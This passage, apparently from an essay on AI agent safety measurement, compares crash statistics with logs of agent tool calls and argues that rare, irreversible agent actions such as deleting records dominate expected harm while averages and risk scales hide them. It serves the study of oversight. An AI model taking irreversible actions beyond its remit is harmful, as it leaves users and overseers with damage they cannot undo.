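Once an analyst has separated fatal crashes from minor ones, giving every crash in a group equal weight causes limited error, because most fatal crashes kill one person. The harm from an AI agent has no such typical size. The same mistaken command could delete one person's holiday photos or a hospital's records.

Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000 actions, were irreversible. That low share is reassuring about the typical action, but it doesn't measure how harmful the worst one could be. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which usually does no harm. A 10-point risk scale also can't represent a millionfold difference in damage, and Anthropic warns that averages can obscure the most extreme uses.

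Suppose ordinary mistakes cost an average of $1 per agent task, and one task in 10 million causes a loss of $1 billion. The rare disaster adds $100 to the expected cost of each task, so it accounts for 99% of the total. Yet a log of a million tasks would probably contain no disaster. A developer who halved the number of ordinary mistakes could report that the rate of severe events had fallen by half, even though the expected cost had fallen by less than 1%.

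Routine data cleaning can make this worse. The Australian hotspot study removed the 1% of events with the highest g-forces for statistical consistency. That may be sensible for a map of risky driving, since extreme readings can come from faulty sensors, but some of the removed readings could have come from the most violent crashes. An AI developer should investigate its most extreme events one by one instead of discarding them.

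Road agencies account for severity by reporting deaths, injuries and damage separately, and developers can do the same for harms that are common enough to count. This doesn't work for a harm that has never happened but could outweigh everything else in the log. Even with a perfect grader, the right unit of exposure and a billion harmless turns, a developer would still need other evidence about that harm, such as tests of what the model can do and limits on what it can access.
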